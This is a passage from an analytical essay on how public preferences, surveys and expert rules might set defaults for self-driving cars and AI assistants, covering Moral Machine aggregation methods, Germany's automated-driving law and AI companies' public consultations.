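*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed rule that is fairer to minorities. Its "angular mean" treats each person's weights as a direction and picks the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. In the example, it protects the user by a margin of less than half a degree. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the cases that arise, a group making up 30 percent of the population will agree with at least 30 percent of the rule's comparisons in the long run. This guarantee is limited because it counts comparisons that nobody disputes. A 30 percent minority that agrees with the majority half the time could lose every dispute and still get more than its 30 percent.

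Baharav and colleagues tried both the ordinary average and the angular mean on Moral Machine weights for 137 countries. The two methods pointed in almost exactly the same direction because the countries were so similar. By the researchers' formula, a typical pair of countries would disagree in only about one comparison in nine. When the researchers kept just the two features that divided the countries most, the ordinary average left at least one country with less than half of the agreement it was due, while the angular mean still gave every country the agreement it was due.

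These results are reassuring only about differences between countries. Each country's weights summarise the choices of many visitors, so a country split evenly between favouring passengers and favouring pedestrians looks the same as one where nobody has a preference. Individuals almost certainly disagree more than countries do, and the choice of method matters more for them.

### Policies that every country would accept

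A company may not need to find the best policy if it can find one that nobody has a strong reason to reject. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a society should consent to when its members disagree. They give three reasons for ruling an option out:

- Too few people approve of it.
- It comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority.
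- A clearly better option is available, such as one that everybody approves of.

For the second reason, they let a group block a share of the options equal to its share of the voters. Suppose people vote on 100 possible policies for an assistant, and landlords make up 10 percent of the voters. The landlords could block a policy if they all disapproved of it and all preferred more than 90 of the 100 policies to it. This would let them keep out the policies that were worst for them, but not every policy they disliked.

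The researchers tested rules based on these ideas in 60 simulated elections with Moral Machine data. The voters were 137 countries, each with 24 weights fitted to the choices of Moral Machine visitors from that country. The candidates in each election were 100 policies, each a random list of 24 weights. In half of the elections, a country approved of a fixed share of the policies, such as the 20 percent that scored highest by its own weights. In the other half, it approved of every policy that agreed with it on most of the dilemmas it had a strong opinion about.

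Every election had at least one policy that all 137 countries approved of. Requiring majority approval never allowed a policy that a minority should have been able to block. The same requirement failed to protect a minority in 37 of 60 comparable elections about who should receive a kidney, and in 50 of 319 votes on chatbot answers to ethical questions.

Majority approval was a fairly easy test to pass in the Moral Machine elections. It let through an average of 27 policies per election that at least one country rejected, although policies with unanimous approval were available. Protecting minorities was not enough on its own either, because in all 60 elections a rule that did only this accepted policies that most countries disapproved of. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues therefore recommend combining the tests.

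The unanimous approval is weak evidence that the world could agree on how cars should choose, because the researchers calculated the approvals from the weights and nobody in the 137 countries saw any of the policies. Unanimity was also easy to reach because the countries' weights were so similar. A policy could win every country's approval by favouring humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, even if some countries disliked how it treated passengers and pedestrians. The votes on chatbot answers, where majority approval did less well, are closer to the problem of setting an assistant's default.

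### Benefit claimants and everyone else

All these methods start from a given list of voters. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) studied a case where the choice of voters matters because one group bears most of the harm. Governments can use AI to decide welfare claims faster, but this may wrongly reject more people. The researchers asked people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would give up for speed.

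The American sample was representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants compared a public servant, who would take eight weeks, with an AI system that was one to six weeks faster but made 5 to 30 percent more false rejections. They rated 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they would accept a loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy for each week saved. In the British survey, which concerned the Universal Credit benefit, the figure was 5 points.

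About half the participants in each survey had to answer as they thought the other group would. The British participants earned three pence for each guess that came within five points of the other group's average.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who claimed benefits (percent) | 20 | 48 |
| How much lower claimants rated the AI (points) | 5.9 | 5.7 |
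| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants (points) | 6.4 too high | 4.2 too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants (points) | 4.8 too low | 0.9 too low |

In the American survey, the errors were about as large as the real gap, so each group seems to have assumed the other thought much as it did. In Britain, claimants predicted most of the gap, and their remaining error could be due to chance. Non-claimants predicted only about a quarter of it, even though they were paid for accuracy. There was no credible evidence that people guessed better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, expected to claim in future or knew somebody who did.

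The third survey gave a more complicated result. In it, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI systems that differed in speed and accuracy. Halving a system's waiting time made claimants 11 percentage points more likely to choose it and non-claimants 19 points more likely. Increasing its false rejections by half made claimants 58 points less likely to choose it and non-claimants 64 points less likely. So claimants cared much less about speed than non-claimants did, but they didn't put more weight on accuracy, even though they are the ones who risk a false rejection. Less consistent choices among claimants can't fully explain this, because they would have shrunk both effects by the same proportion.

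Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan conclude from the three surveys that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand claimants. The British results strongly support this, but the American results are more mixed. In the third survey, claimants underestimated how much accuracy mattered to non-claimants by 8.0 points, while non-claimants overestimated how much it mattered to claimants by 4.9. Claimants did better only at predicting the importance of speed. It seems safer to say that neither group can reliably speak for the other.

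### When few respondents bear the harm

Only one in five people in the representative American sample claimed benefits, so the overall average was about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' rating but 4.7 points above the claimants'. A larger or better sample would not change this, because a survey that represents the population correctly will mostly reflect the views of people who don't claim benefits. The six-point gap between the groups is modest on a 100-point scale and would often leave the decision unchanged. But a government that looked only at the average could easily adopt a system that most claimants don't accept, even though most people do.

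Counting everyone equally can do more damage when the harm is concentrated. Suppose a default for deposit letters benefits each of nine tenants by 1 and harms one landlord by 20. Nine in ten would vote for it out of self-interest, although it does more than twice as much harm as good. Someone behind a veil of ignorance, equally likely to be any of the ten, would expect to lose 1.1 and should reject it. This suggests that people's influence should depend partly on how much they stand to lose.

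That loss is hard to measure, because landlords would have a reason to exaggerate it and tenants a reason to play it down. Giving each group half of the influence avoids having to measure it, but with these numbers a vote would then end in a tie. The proportional veto would protect landlords only if the default were among the very worst policies on offer for them. For an assistant, it may also be unclear who counts as a bystander, since that includes anyone a future user might write about.

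The welfare case is also only a limited guide to conflicts between users and bystanders. Claimants bear both the wait for a decision and the harm if it is wrong, so they can weigh both sides of the trade-off. If taxpayers' costs are similar either way, it seems reasonable to give the claimants' view most of the weight. A landlord, by contrast, gains nothing from a tenant's letter. If only landlords counted, an assistant might write no letters, and honest tenants would lose their deposits. Bystanders need enough influence that users cannot outvote them, but not so much that they can ignore what the user loses.

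One practical approach is to recruit each affected group separately. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project that did this on a small scale for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models fitted to their answers predicted their choices about 90 percent of the time. A company could similarly survey tenants and landlords about deposit letters, without asking either group to guess what the other wants.

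Someone would still have to decide how much weight each group's answers get. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), a study of assistants that make a joint choice for two users, distinguishes the method of combining preferences from the authority to choose that method. A company that picks the method after seeing the answers can often pick one that produces the default it already wanted. It could guard against this by committing to a method in advance, or by publishing the results under several methods. If they all produce the same default, the choice among them doesn't matter, though people may still dispute whether any majority has the authority to settle the question. If the results differ, the company has to explain why it gave the landlords' answers the weight it did.

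## Germany's rules for automated cars and the authority of public opinion

Germany relied on experts and parliament, rather than a survey, to limit how self-driving cars may choose between people. In 2016 its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission, whose 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. It published 20 rules in June 2017, more than a year before the main Moral Machine results appeared.

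### What the Commission allowed and forbade

Several of the rules try to keep the car out of dilemmas altogether, for example through defensive driving and better brakes. If harm is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. A real choice between one human life and another, according to the Commission, depends so much on the particular situation that nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. Rule 9 nevertheless contains three prohibitions and one permission for such programs:

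- They must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- They must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The Commission reconciles its ban on offsetting victims with its permission to reduce their number by separating the time before a crash from the emergency itself. Before a crash, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a program that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including those it later harms, much like compulsory vaccination. The Commission refuses to let a car kill one person to save several in an emergency. It follows a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law allowing the air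 force to shoot down hijacked planes, because shooting them down would treat the innocent people on board as mere instruments. The Commission's members could not agree on cases where several people are already in danger and the only question is how many the car can save.

The condition that everyone must benefit equally is hard to meet. In the invented town where everyone rides and walks, cars that minimise deaths cut each resident's yearly risk from 100 to 10 in a million. But a resident who never walks would face no risk from these crashes if all cars protected their passengers, so switching to cars that minimise deaths would raise that person's risk from 0 to 10 in a million. The argument works best when people regularly swap roles, which tenants and landlords seldom do. It is therefore hard to argue that a default for deposit letters is in everybody's interest beforehand.

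The rule against sacrificing uninvolved people comes closest to addressing a conflict between user and bystander, but it is unclear how it applies. The Commission describes a car on a mountain road that comes upon children playing. The car can drive over the cliff, killing its driver, or continue towards the children. The Commission says nobody may require drivers or passengers to give up their lives, so protecting them is not automatically less important than protecting innocent people. But if continuing towards the children counts as sacrificing them, the car must go over the cliff, which imposes the very duty the Commission rejects. If only swerving into somebody counts, the car may drive on. The rule much more clearly forbids swerving into a person on the pavement to save the car's passenger.

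### What the law adopted

The German government's March 2021 bill on driverless vehicles, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), requires an accident-avoidance system that aims to prevent and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid causing harm, it must consider the importance of what each option would harm and give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

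The bill's explanatory notes credit the Ethics Commission and appeal to the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. According to the notes, the bill does not go through individual dilemmas because any such list would leave gaps. A Bundestag paper recommended adopting an amended version with the votes of the CDU/CSU, SPD and FDP. The law came into force in July 2021. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, call it the first national framework for vehicles at this level of automation.

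The bill had no equivalent of the rule that people who create risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved. A government decree partly filled this gap in June 2022. Under the decree, if a car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering other road users or uninvolved third parties, it must not rank those people's protection below that of its occupants. This rules out a car that always puts its passengers first but seems to allow one that treats everybody alike, so it is weaker than a ban on sacrificing bystanders.

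Another provision is closer to an assistant's situation. The Deutscher Bundestag bill gives each driverless vehicle a human supervisor, who can prescribe a manoeuvre when the vehicle cannot continue by itself. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre, and if it would endanger other people in traffic or uninvolved persons, the vehicle must refuse and bring itself into a safe state. German lawmakers thus proposed that a machine should disobey the person in charge of it to protect a bystander. The comparison is limited because a car's sensors can often detect a cyclist in its path, whereas an assistant cannot detect whether a tenant is lying.

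### Where the rules and the majorities part

The table compares the German provisions with the choices made on the Moral Machine.

| Question | Ethics Commission | Law or decree | Moral Machine choices (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Humans first | Human life has the highest priority | 79 for humans |
| Younger or older | No distinction | No distinction | 74.5 for the younger |
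| Women or men | No distinction | No distinction | 56 for women |
| More or fewer people | Reducing injuries may be justifiable | No specific rule | 75.5 for more people |
| Passengers or people outside | Must not sacrifice the uninvolved | People outside must not rank lower | 55 for pedestrians |

Awad and colleagues compared some of the German rules with public preferences. They found that the two clearly agreed about animals but clearly conflicted about age, since the four characters that visitors spared most often were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They also noted that the public would strongly support a program that saves more people, although the German rules do not require one.

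When respondents could ask for equal treatment, support for favouring children varied with the wording, so the clash over age is less certain than the table suggests. Given that option, large majorities wanted cars to ignore sex, so the apparent clash over sex largely disappears. These results should give supporters of the ban on using personal features only limited reassurance, because if the ban were right only because a better questionnaire supported it, another questionnaire could make it wrong.

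On how to weigh passengers against people outside the car, the decree fits the survey answers fairly well. It is compatible with equal treatment, the most common answer when Bigman and Gray offered it as an option, and with the website's slight preference for pedestrians. It fits less well with what people want to buy, because participants in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues preferred to own a car that protected its passengers, and carmakers are not allowed to sell one in Germany that puts passengers above everyone else.

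None of these provisions specifies exactly what a car should do. In *Enter Technico*, a review of a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, Hölzer (2025) argues that a car facing a crash should brake by default rather than take evasive action. Engineers can implement this more easily than a comparison of victims, and it resembles the preference people expressed in surveys with uncertain outcomes. But it isn't neutral between passengers and bystanders. At the mouth of the tunnel, a car that brakes in its lane never sacrifices its passenger, and the child dies if the car can't stop in time. Hölzer himself warns that a drop in total crashes can hide a shift of risk from occupants to vulnerable road users.

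### Why public judgements might bind designers

Designers who decide how a car distributes danger have power over people who did not choose them. The people at risk therefore have a claim to be heard, and experts are not an impartial substitute. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving included two car company executives and the president of Germany's largest motorists' club. Judging by the posts the commission lists for its members, none came from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists. A survey could give pedestrians and cyclists the say that the commission did not give them.

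However, this argument supports democratic decisions more than surveys. A parliament debates a law in public, voters can replace its members, and courts can check whether the law violates anyone's rights. Visitors to the Moral Machine never agreed to legislate, and most of the people their choices would affect had never heard of the site. Where an elected parliament has decided, as in Germany, a contrary survey result doesn't entitle a carmaker to overrule it. But no parliament has voted on most of the defaults that an AI assistant's makers set. If the makers don't consult the public, a few employees often decide, so even an imperfect survey could make the result more legitimate.

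Awad and colleagues put more weight on public acceptance. They argue that agreement among ethicists would be useless if citizens rejected the solution and refused to use self-driving cars, which might lead to many more deaths than the dilemmas themselves. This gives designers a reason to care about public opinion even when they think it is mistaken. The strength of that reason depends on whether people would really refuse to use the cars, and what people say they would buy is weak evidence of that. Designers could also respond by explaining an unpopular rule instead of changing it.

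The most ambitious argument is that public judgements are evidence of what is right. Moral philosophers test their theories against intuitions about cases, and it is hard to see why only philosophers' intuitions should count. They are a small group with similar training, and may share blind spots that a bus driver or a wheelchair user would notice. If people with different backgrounds widely agreed on a judgement, that would be some sign that it is not just a local prejudice.

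Such agreement could be strong evidence, according to the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each person independently has a 55 percent chance of choosing the correct one. The majority in a group of 101 is then right about 84 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 about 99.9 percent of the time. With millions of people, the majority would be virtually certain to be right.

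But if each person has only a 45 percent chance of being right, the same arithmetic makes the majority of a large group almost certainly wrong. People who grew up with the same stereotypes also don't judge independently, so asking more of them adds little. Applied to the Moral Machine, the theorem would prove too much, because it would support the 56 percent preference for saving women as strongly as the 55 percent preference for saving pedestrians, and the preference for executives over homeless people more strongly than either. Large numbers help only if there is already some reason to think that people judge this kind of question well.

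### Why a majority may not be enough

The preference for executives is the clearest reason not to let a survey decide. If carmakers followed it, homeless people would face extra danger because others think less of them. Rights exist partly to protect people from this, so a majority's approval can't justify it. Bigman and Gray's participants did reject such discrimination when they had the option, which is encouraging, but if surveys decided, homeless people's safety would depend on how somebody designed the questions. The German law protects them whatever a survey finds, provided that social status counts as a personal characteristic.

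In *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019), the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques objects that the website presents individual choices, while the program in a fleet of cars is a policy that affects the whole of society. A visitor who spares an executive rather than a homeless person may think they are only breaking a tie in one strange accident. If every car in a city followed the same rule, homeless people would know that each passing vehicle was programmed to give their lives less weight. Some visitors might well make the same choice after considering this, but they were not asked to consider it.

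The Moral Machine asked people to judge unfamiliar cases without any discussion or opposing arguments. Their answers may show their first reactions, but these have limited weight as evidence about morality, since people often revise them when they hear a good objection. This supports Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin, who rejected the Moral Machine as a basis for policy in their 2019 letter to *Nature*. The objection is weaker against a survey that gives people time and information.

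People's preferences also can't show by themselves what designers should do, because, as David Hume observed, one can't derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. Three quarters of choices favoured the young, but it doesn't follow that cars should favour them. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as "designers should do what most people prefer". A survey can't establish this premise, because one would first have to know whether to follow the survey.

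Hume's objection is correct but easy to overstate. It applies equally to the German constitution, since a constitution's protection of dignity doesn't by itself prove that dignity matters. Survey results can still support a moral conclusion when combined with a moral premise, which can be a modest one. For example, if it is wrong to impose a risk on people without a justification they could accept, it matters a great deal which justifications they do accept.

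### Testing preferences against ethical theories

In 2021 the philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed a way to combine public preferences with ethical theory, which they call "collective reflective equilibrium in practice". It builds on John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. In the collective version, the judgements come from data about the public. Policymakers test these preferences against ethical theories before using them, which can filter out preferences based on prejudice. Conflict with nearly everyone's considered judgement can also count against a theory. Savulescu and colleagues accept that public preferences do not directly reveal what is right, but think policy should still take them into account.

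Some of the Moral Machine's results are easy to sort by how well ethical theories support them. Hardly any theory supports saving executives because of their status, so that preference can be set aside. The preference for saving more people has much stronger support. It follows directly from theories that judge actions by their consequences, and people who didn't know which role they would have in a crash would often choose it too. Theories of individual rights may still forbid particular ways of saving more people, such as steering into somebody who was not in danger.

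Age is much harder. Saving a child usually saves more years of life, and an older person has arguably already had a fair share of life. But the principle of equal dignity suggests that a person's claim to rescue should not weaken with age. Survey answers also change with the wording, so it is hard to use either moral theory or public opinion to correct the other. Policymakers would still have to choose, and Germany chose to treat people equally regardless of age.

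The procedure also gives a lot of power to whoever runs it. An ethicist can call a popular preference a prejudice if they dislike it, and can usually find a theory to support it if they don't. Publishing the reasons for each exclusion would help, as would having people with opposing views do the sorting. Paulo and Kirchmair take a similar middle position. Hölzer reports that they think morality is found neither in the "ivory tower" nor simply in what most laypeople believe, and that they want regulators to consider both theory and public opinion.

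### Deciding, choosing within limits and warning

Whether these objections succeed depends on how a designer uses the survey. The designer could adopt the majority's preference as the rule for the car or assistant, or use the survey to choose between options that all respect people's rights. The designer could also use it only to predict which decisions will meet with resistance and need explaining.

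The case against letting a survey decide seems conclusive. A majority can endorse discrimination, and the result wouldn't show that this was a mistake. Better sampling and more reflection would make this less likely, but a popular violation of somebody's rights would still be unacceptable. The arguments from legitimacy and acceptance don't justify letting a survey decide either, since both are compatible with firm limits on what a majority may choose.

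If the public chooses only within set limits, the objection about discrimination no longer applies, because the limits exclude discriminatory options beforehand. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is also easier to bridge, because when several options are morally permissible and somebody has to pick one, it is reasonable to let the people who will live with the result do so. People may still answer without reflection, so the survey has to explain the options properly.

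A good candidate for this role is how cautious a car should be when it can't tell what is in front of it. Suppose that overlooking a person is $r$ times as bad as braking for nothing, and that the car's software gives a probability $p$ that the object is a person. Treating it as a person has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + r}.$$

If braking needlessly is as bad as overlooking a person, the car brakes only when the probability that a person is there exceeds 50 percent. If overlooking a person is 99 times as bad, it brakes above 1 percent, which means braking for many more shadows and plastic bags. Rights rule out some values of the ratio $r$ and require the same value for a homeless person as for an executive, but they don't determine a single number. Engineers can't avoid choosing a value, because software that picks the most probable category treats all errors as equally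 bad.

In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) asked the public about such costs in an online survey and collected 5,045 proposals. Answers from a passenger's perspective differed significantly from those of someone outside the car, and the differences affected how reliably the software detected pedestrians at a critical distance. The researchers neither recommend using the results in cars nor advise against it. Their findings show that a survey used for this purpose still needs a fair balance between users and bystanders. The same is true of a survey that asks how likely it must be that a tenant is lying before an assistant refuses to write the letter.

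A survey has to meet the lowest standard when it is used only to warn designers about public reaction. Even prejudiced or hasty answers can help predict a prejudiced or hasty reaction, and predicting a reaction doesn't mean endorsing it. Awad and colleagues use their result about children this way. They say that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but that those who give children no special status must explain why and expect a strong backlash when a car kills a child. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin therefore go too far if they would exclude even this use. Bad measurement can still make a warning unreliable, since a survey with a self-selected sample or forced choices may wrongly predict outrage or fail to predict it.

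Germany's constitution and road traffic law set most of the limits for its carmakers. The makers of an AI assistant are bound by laws against fraud and discrimination, but these leave many conflicts between a user and a bystander unresolved. The makers would have to set the remaining limits themselves before seeing the survey results, because otherwise they could choose limits that favour the answer they wanted.

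## How AI companies have used public consultations to set defaults

AI companies have asked the public how assistants should behave, but mostly about choices that affect only the user. In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people rank possible assistant answers. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and agreed to change some of the text where the two differed.

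### From a ranking to a rule

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI consulted people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI's researchers selected artificial requests on which people might reasonably disagree about the best response, and each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 of them. Participants saw four answers to each request, three representing different opinions about how to respond and one from GPT-4o. They ranked the answers, gave their reasons, scored criteria the researchers had written and added their own.

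Participants did not review the Spec itself, so OpenAI tested whether it matched their views by giving it to a reasoning model and having the model rank the same answers. When the model was GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

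The 80 percent figure is probably the share of answer pairs that the model and the participants ranked in the same order. Four answers form six pairs, and a random ranking would match a participant's on half of them, on average. Suppose that, for the deposit letter, the model ranks asking for photographs first, then writing the letter, then a polite refusal, then a curt refusal. A participant who swaps the first two agrees with the model on five of the six pairs, or 83 percent, but wants a different default. A high score can therefore hide disagreement about the top answer, which is the only one that sets the default. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text of the Spec.

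OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model searched for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes to the Spec. The ranking model then ranked again using each revised version, and OpenAI kept the changes that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher could pick up subtler points, and in one conversation only this method revealed that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have endorsed them.

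OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside because they conflicted with its principles or were not feasible. Some proposals only clarified wording that people could misread, while others would have changed a principle. The reviewers also considered risks that don't show up in a single conversation, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. OpenAI said participants had overlooked risks such as targeted political persuasion and the effects of erotica on child safety and emotional reliance. Proposals to loosen the rules in those two areas were probably among those it held back.

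Political persuasion sets users against bystanders. If a campaigner asks for a message that plays on one voter's fears, the campaigner is the user and the voter is the bystander. But participants ranked answers to single requests and had little reason to imagine a million such messages. OpenAI's staff considered the harm from persuasion at that scale afterwards, on their own. Someone needed to consider it, and the company knew more than the participants about how people misuse its products, but this meant that the company, rather than the public, judged the harm to outsiders. OpenAI could have described the risk to participants and asked them to rank the answers again.

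### A constitution written by a thousand Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into AI, had tried a different method in 2023. Members of the public proposed the rules instead of ranking answers. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 US adults contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people who had never come across generative AI.

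The researchers supplied 21 statements to get participants started. They removed duplicates and nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because changing a chatbot's principles could not give it the ability to report anything. That was a fair description of the model they were training, but an agent that can send emails does not have this limitation. The removal meant that participants never voted on the proposal closest to the later dispute over police reporting.

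To choose among the remaining statements, software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the product of its approval rates in the two groups:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s),$$

where $s$ is the statement and $g$ is a group. The statements that made it into the constitution scored at least 0.723. Suppose 95 percent of a group with four fifths of the voters agree with a statement, and 60 percent of the other group do. Overall approval is 88 percent, but the score is only 0.57, so the statement fails. A statement with 86 percent approval in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

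This rule protects people who vote differently from the majority. Bystanders need a different kind of protection because they do not necessarily vote alike. For example, landlords could be spread evenly across both voting groups, and a proposed AI rule that harmed them could still score well in each.

Participants agreed about most statements, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a sign of common ground. Some of this agreement may reflect the voting method, which didn't make participants choose between statements. One principle in the resulting constitution favours the response least likely to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A participant could vote for that and also for a statement that the AI should be as helpful to the user as possible, without deciding which matters more when they conflict. The researchers left such conflicts to the model, and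 acknowledge that resolving them will need much more human input.

In a later experiment, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents represented simulated people in discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the participants already agreed. To get real disagreement, the researchers forced trade-offs by making participants divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Simulated people may be more agreeable than real ones, but real people are also likely to appear to agree in a vote where every attractive principle can win.

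Anthropic's method produced a usable model. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the one Anthropic was using for Claude. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

In one of their examples, they complained to both models about a shopper with too many items in the express checkout. The model with the public's constitution recommended giving other people the benefit of the doubt, while the other declined to judge the shopper. Neither joined in criticising a bystander who wasn't there to respond. That is encouraging after the experiments on flattery, but it is only one anecdote about a trivial offence.

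### Agents that ask permission

More recent consultations have focused on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or transferring money. The Collective Intelligence Project regularly surveys people around the world in a series called Global Dialogues. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that seven rounds reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The sixth round, with more than a thousand participants, was about agents. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics, even if this makes the agents slower.

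This is a large majority, but the question concerns the user's time and safety. The agent asks its user for permission, not the people its action might harm. A tenant who exaggerates in a deposit letter will approve the letter, and a manager whose assistant hoards meeting rooms will approve every booking. Respondents who support permission-seeking agents could therefore hold any view about how an agent should treat strangers.

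Asking permission might still protect bystanders a little. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated less when they had to spell out the lie than when they could turn a dial towards profit. Some tenants may hesitate if an agent shows them the sentence "I left the flat spotless" and asks whether it is true. This is a guess, since the experiments did not test it, and asking would not stop tenants who are comfortable lying.

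The survey's other questions about mistakes also focus on users. Three quarters of participants thought automatic refunds were very important when an AI makes a financial error, and 94 percent of those who used AI daily at work wanted a person to step in when it goes wrong. A refund compensates the user whose money the agent lost, but a landlord who has paid out on a false claim would need some way to complain to the company, which the refund question does not cover.

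The results informed a smaller but more in-depth exercise at Stanford University in November 2025. *People Shaping AI*, from the university's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the exercise, a deliberative poll that surveyed people before and after they read balanced material and discussed it. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, also questioned experts. Unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, the participants heard arguments before giving their final answers. The companies taking part were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft.

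Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these riskier uses if the agent protected privacy or had to get approval before completing an action. Here too, the main trade-off is between the benefits to the user and the risks to the user. Privacy is a partial exception, because an agent that reads someone's messages also handles information about the people who wrote them.

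Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants consistently prioritised being informed when they are interacting with an AI agent. This finding could matter more to bystanders than other findings, because it includes people who deal with somebody else's agent, such as a landlord who receives an email written by a tenant's agent. Disclosure would disadvantage the tenant if the landlord took the email less seriously. However, participants may have pictured their own agent or a company's customer service, so the finding does not show that they would accept this disadvantage as users.

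### Who chose the questions and who could reject the answers

The table shows who controlled each consultation and which conflict was most prominent in it.

| Consultation | Who chose the questions | Who decides what to do with the answers | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI's internal reviewers | What users may request against limits on content |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Participants, with initial statements and moderation by the researchers | The researchers | None, because participants voted on each statement separately |
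| Stanford, 2025 | The organisers, including partner companies | Each company | An agent's usefulness against the user's control and safety |
| Global Dialogues, sixth round | The Collective Intelligence Project | Developers and policymakers who read the results | Speed against the user's control |

In every case, the company consulted the public but kept the final decision. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab hopes that companies will "benefit from considered public perspectives", which leaves each company free to ignore them. A company has good reasons to keep the final decision, since it is legally responsible for its product and a small sample of the public can be wrong. The power to choose the questions may matter more, because a company can avoid having to reject the public's answer by not asking the question.

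A company can choose questions that favour users without acting in bad faith. If it wants to improve a product, it naturally asks people how they would like to use it. Respondents then imagine themselves as customers, and everyone involved thinks of the trade-offs customers face. To learn about bystanders, the company would have to recruit people who have received letters written by an assistant or had their messages read by someone else's agent.

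The last three consultations in the table are also less independent of each other than they seem. The Collective Intelligence Project ran Global Dialogues, helped design Anthropic's experiment, and was among the groups that checked Stanford's briefing materials for balance. This overlap is no reason to doubt any single result, but if all three consultations overlooked the same question, it could partly explain why.

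AI representatives could give absent bystanders a voice. In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 746 people helped set a safety budget in three ways: by joining the discussion themselves, by having an AI agent interview them and speak for them, or by giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most preferred to take part themselves, but they preferred having their own agent to relying on the single AI. A company could interview landlords once and have their agents take part in many discussions about letters. In the experiments with simulated people, however, agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, so landlords could lose influence just by asking their agents to be polite.

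### What the companies' own documents say about other people

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The Spec rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation.

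Two of the other values cover bystanders. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Neither is limited to users, so a landlord has some claim to consideration, but neither specifies how much the landlord's interests should count against the tenant's.

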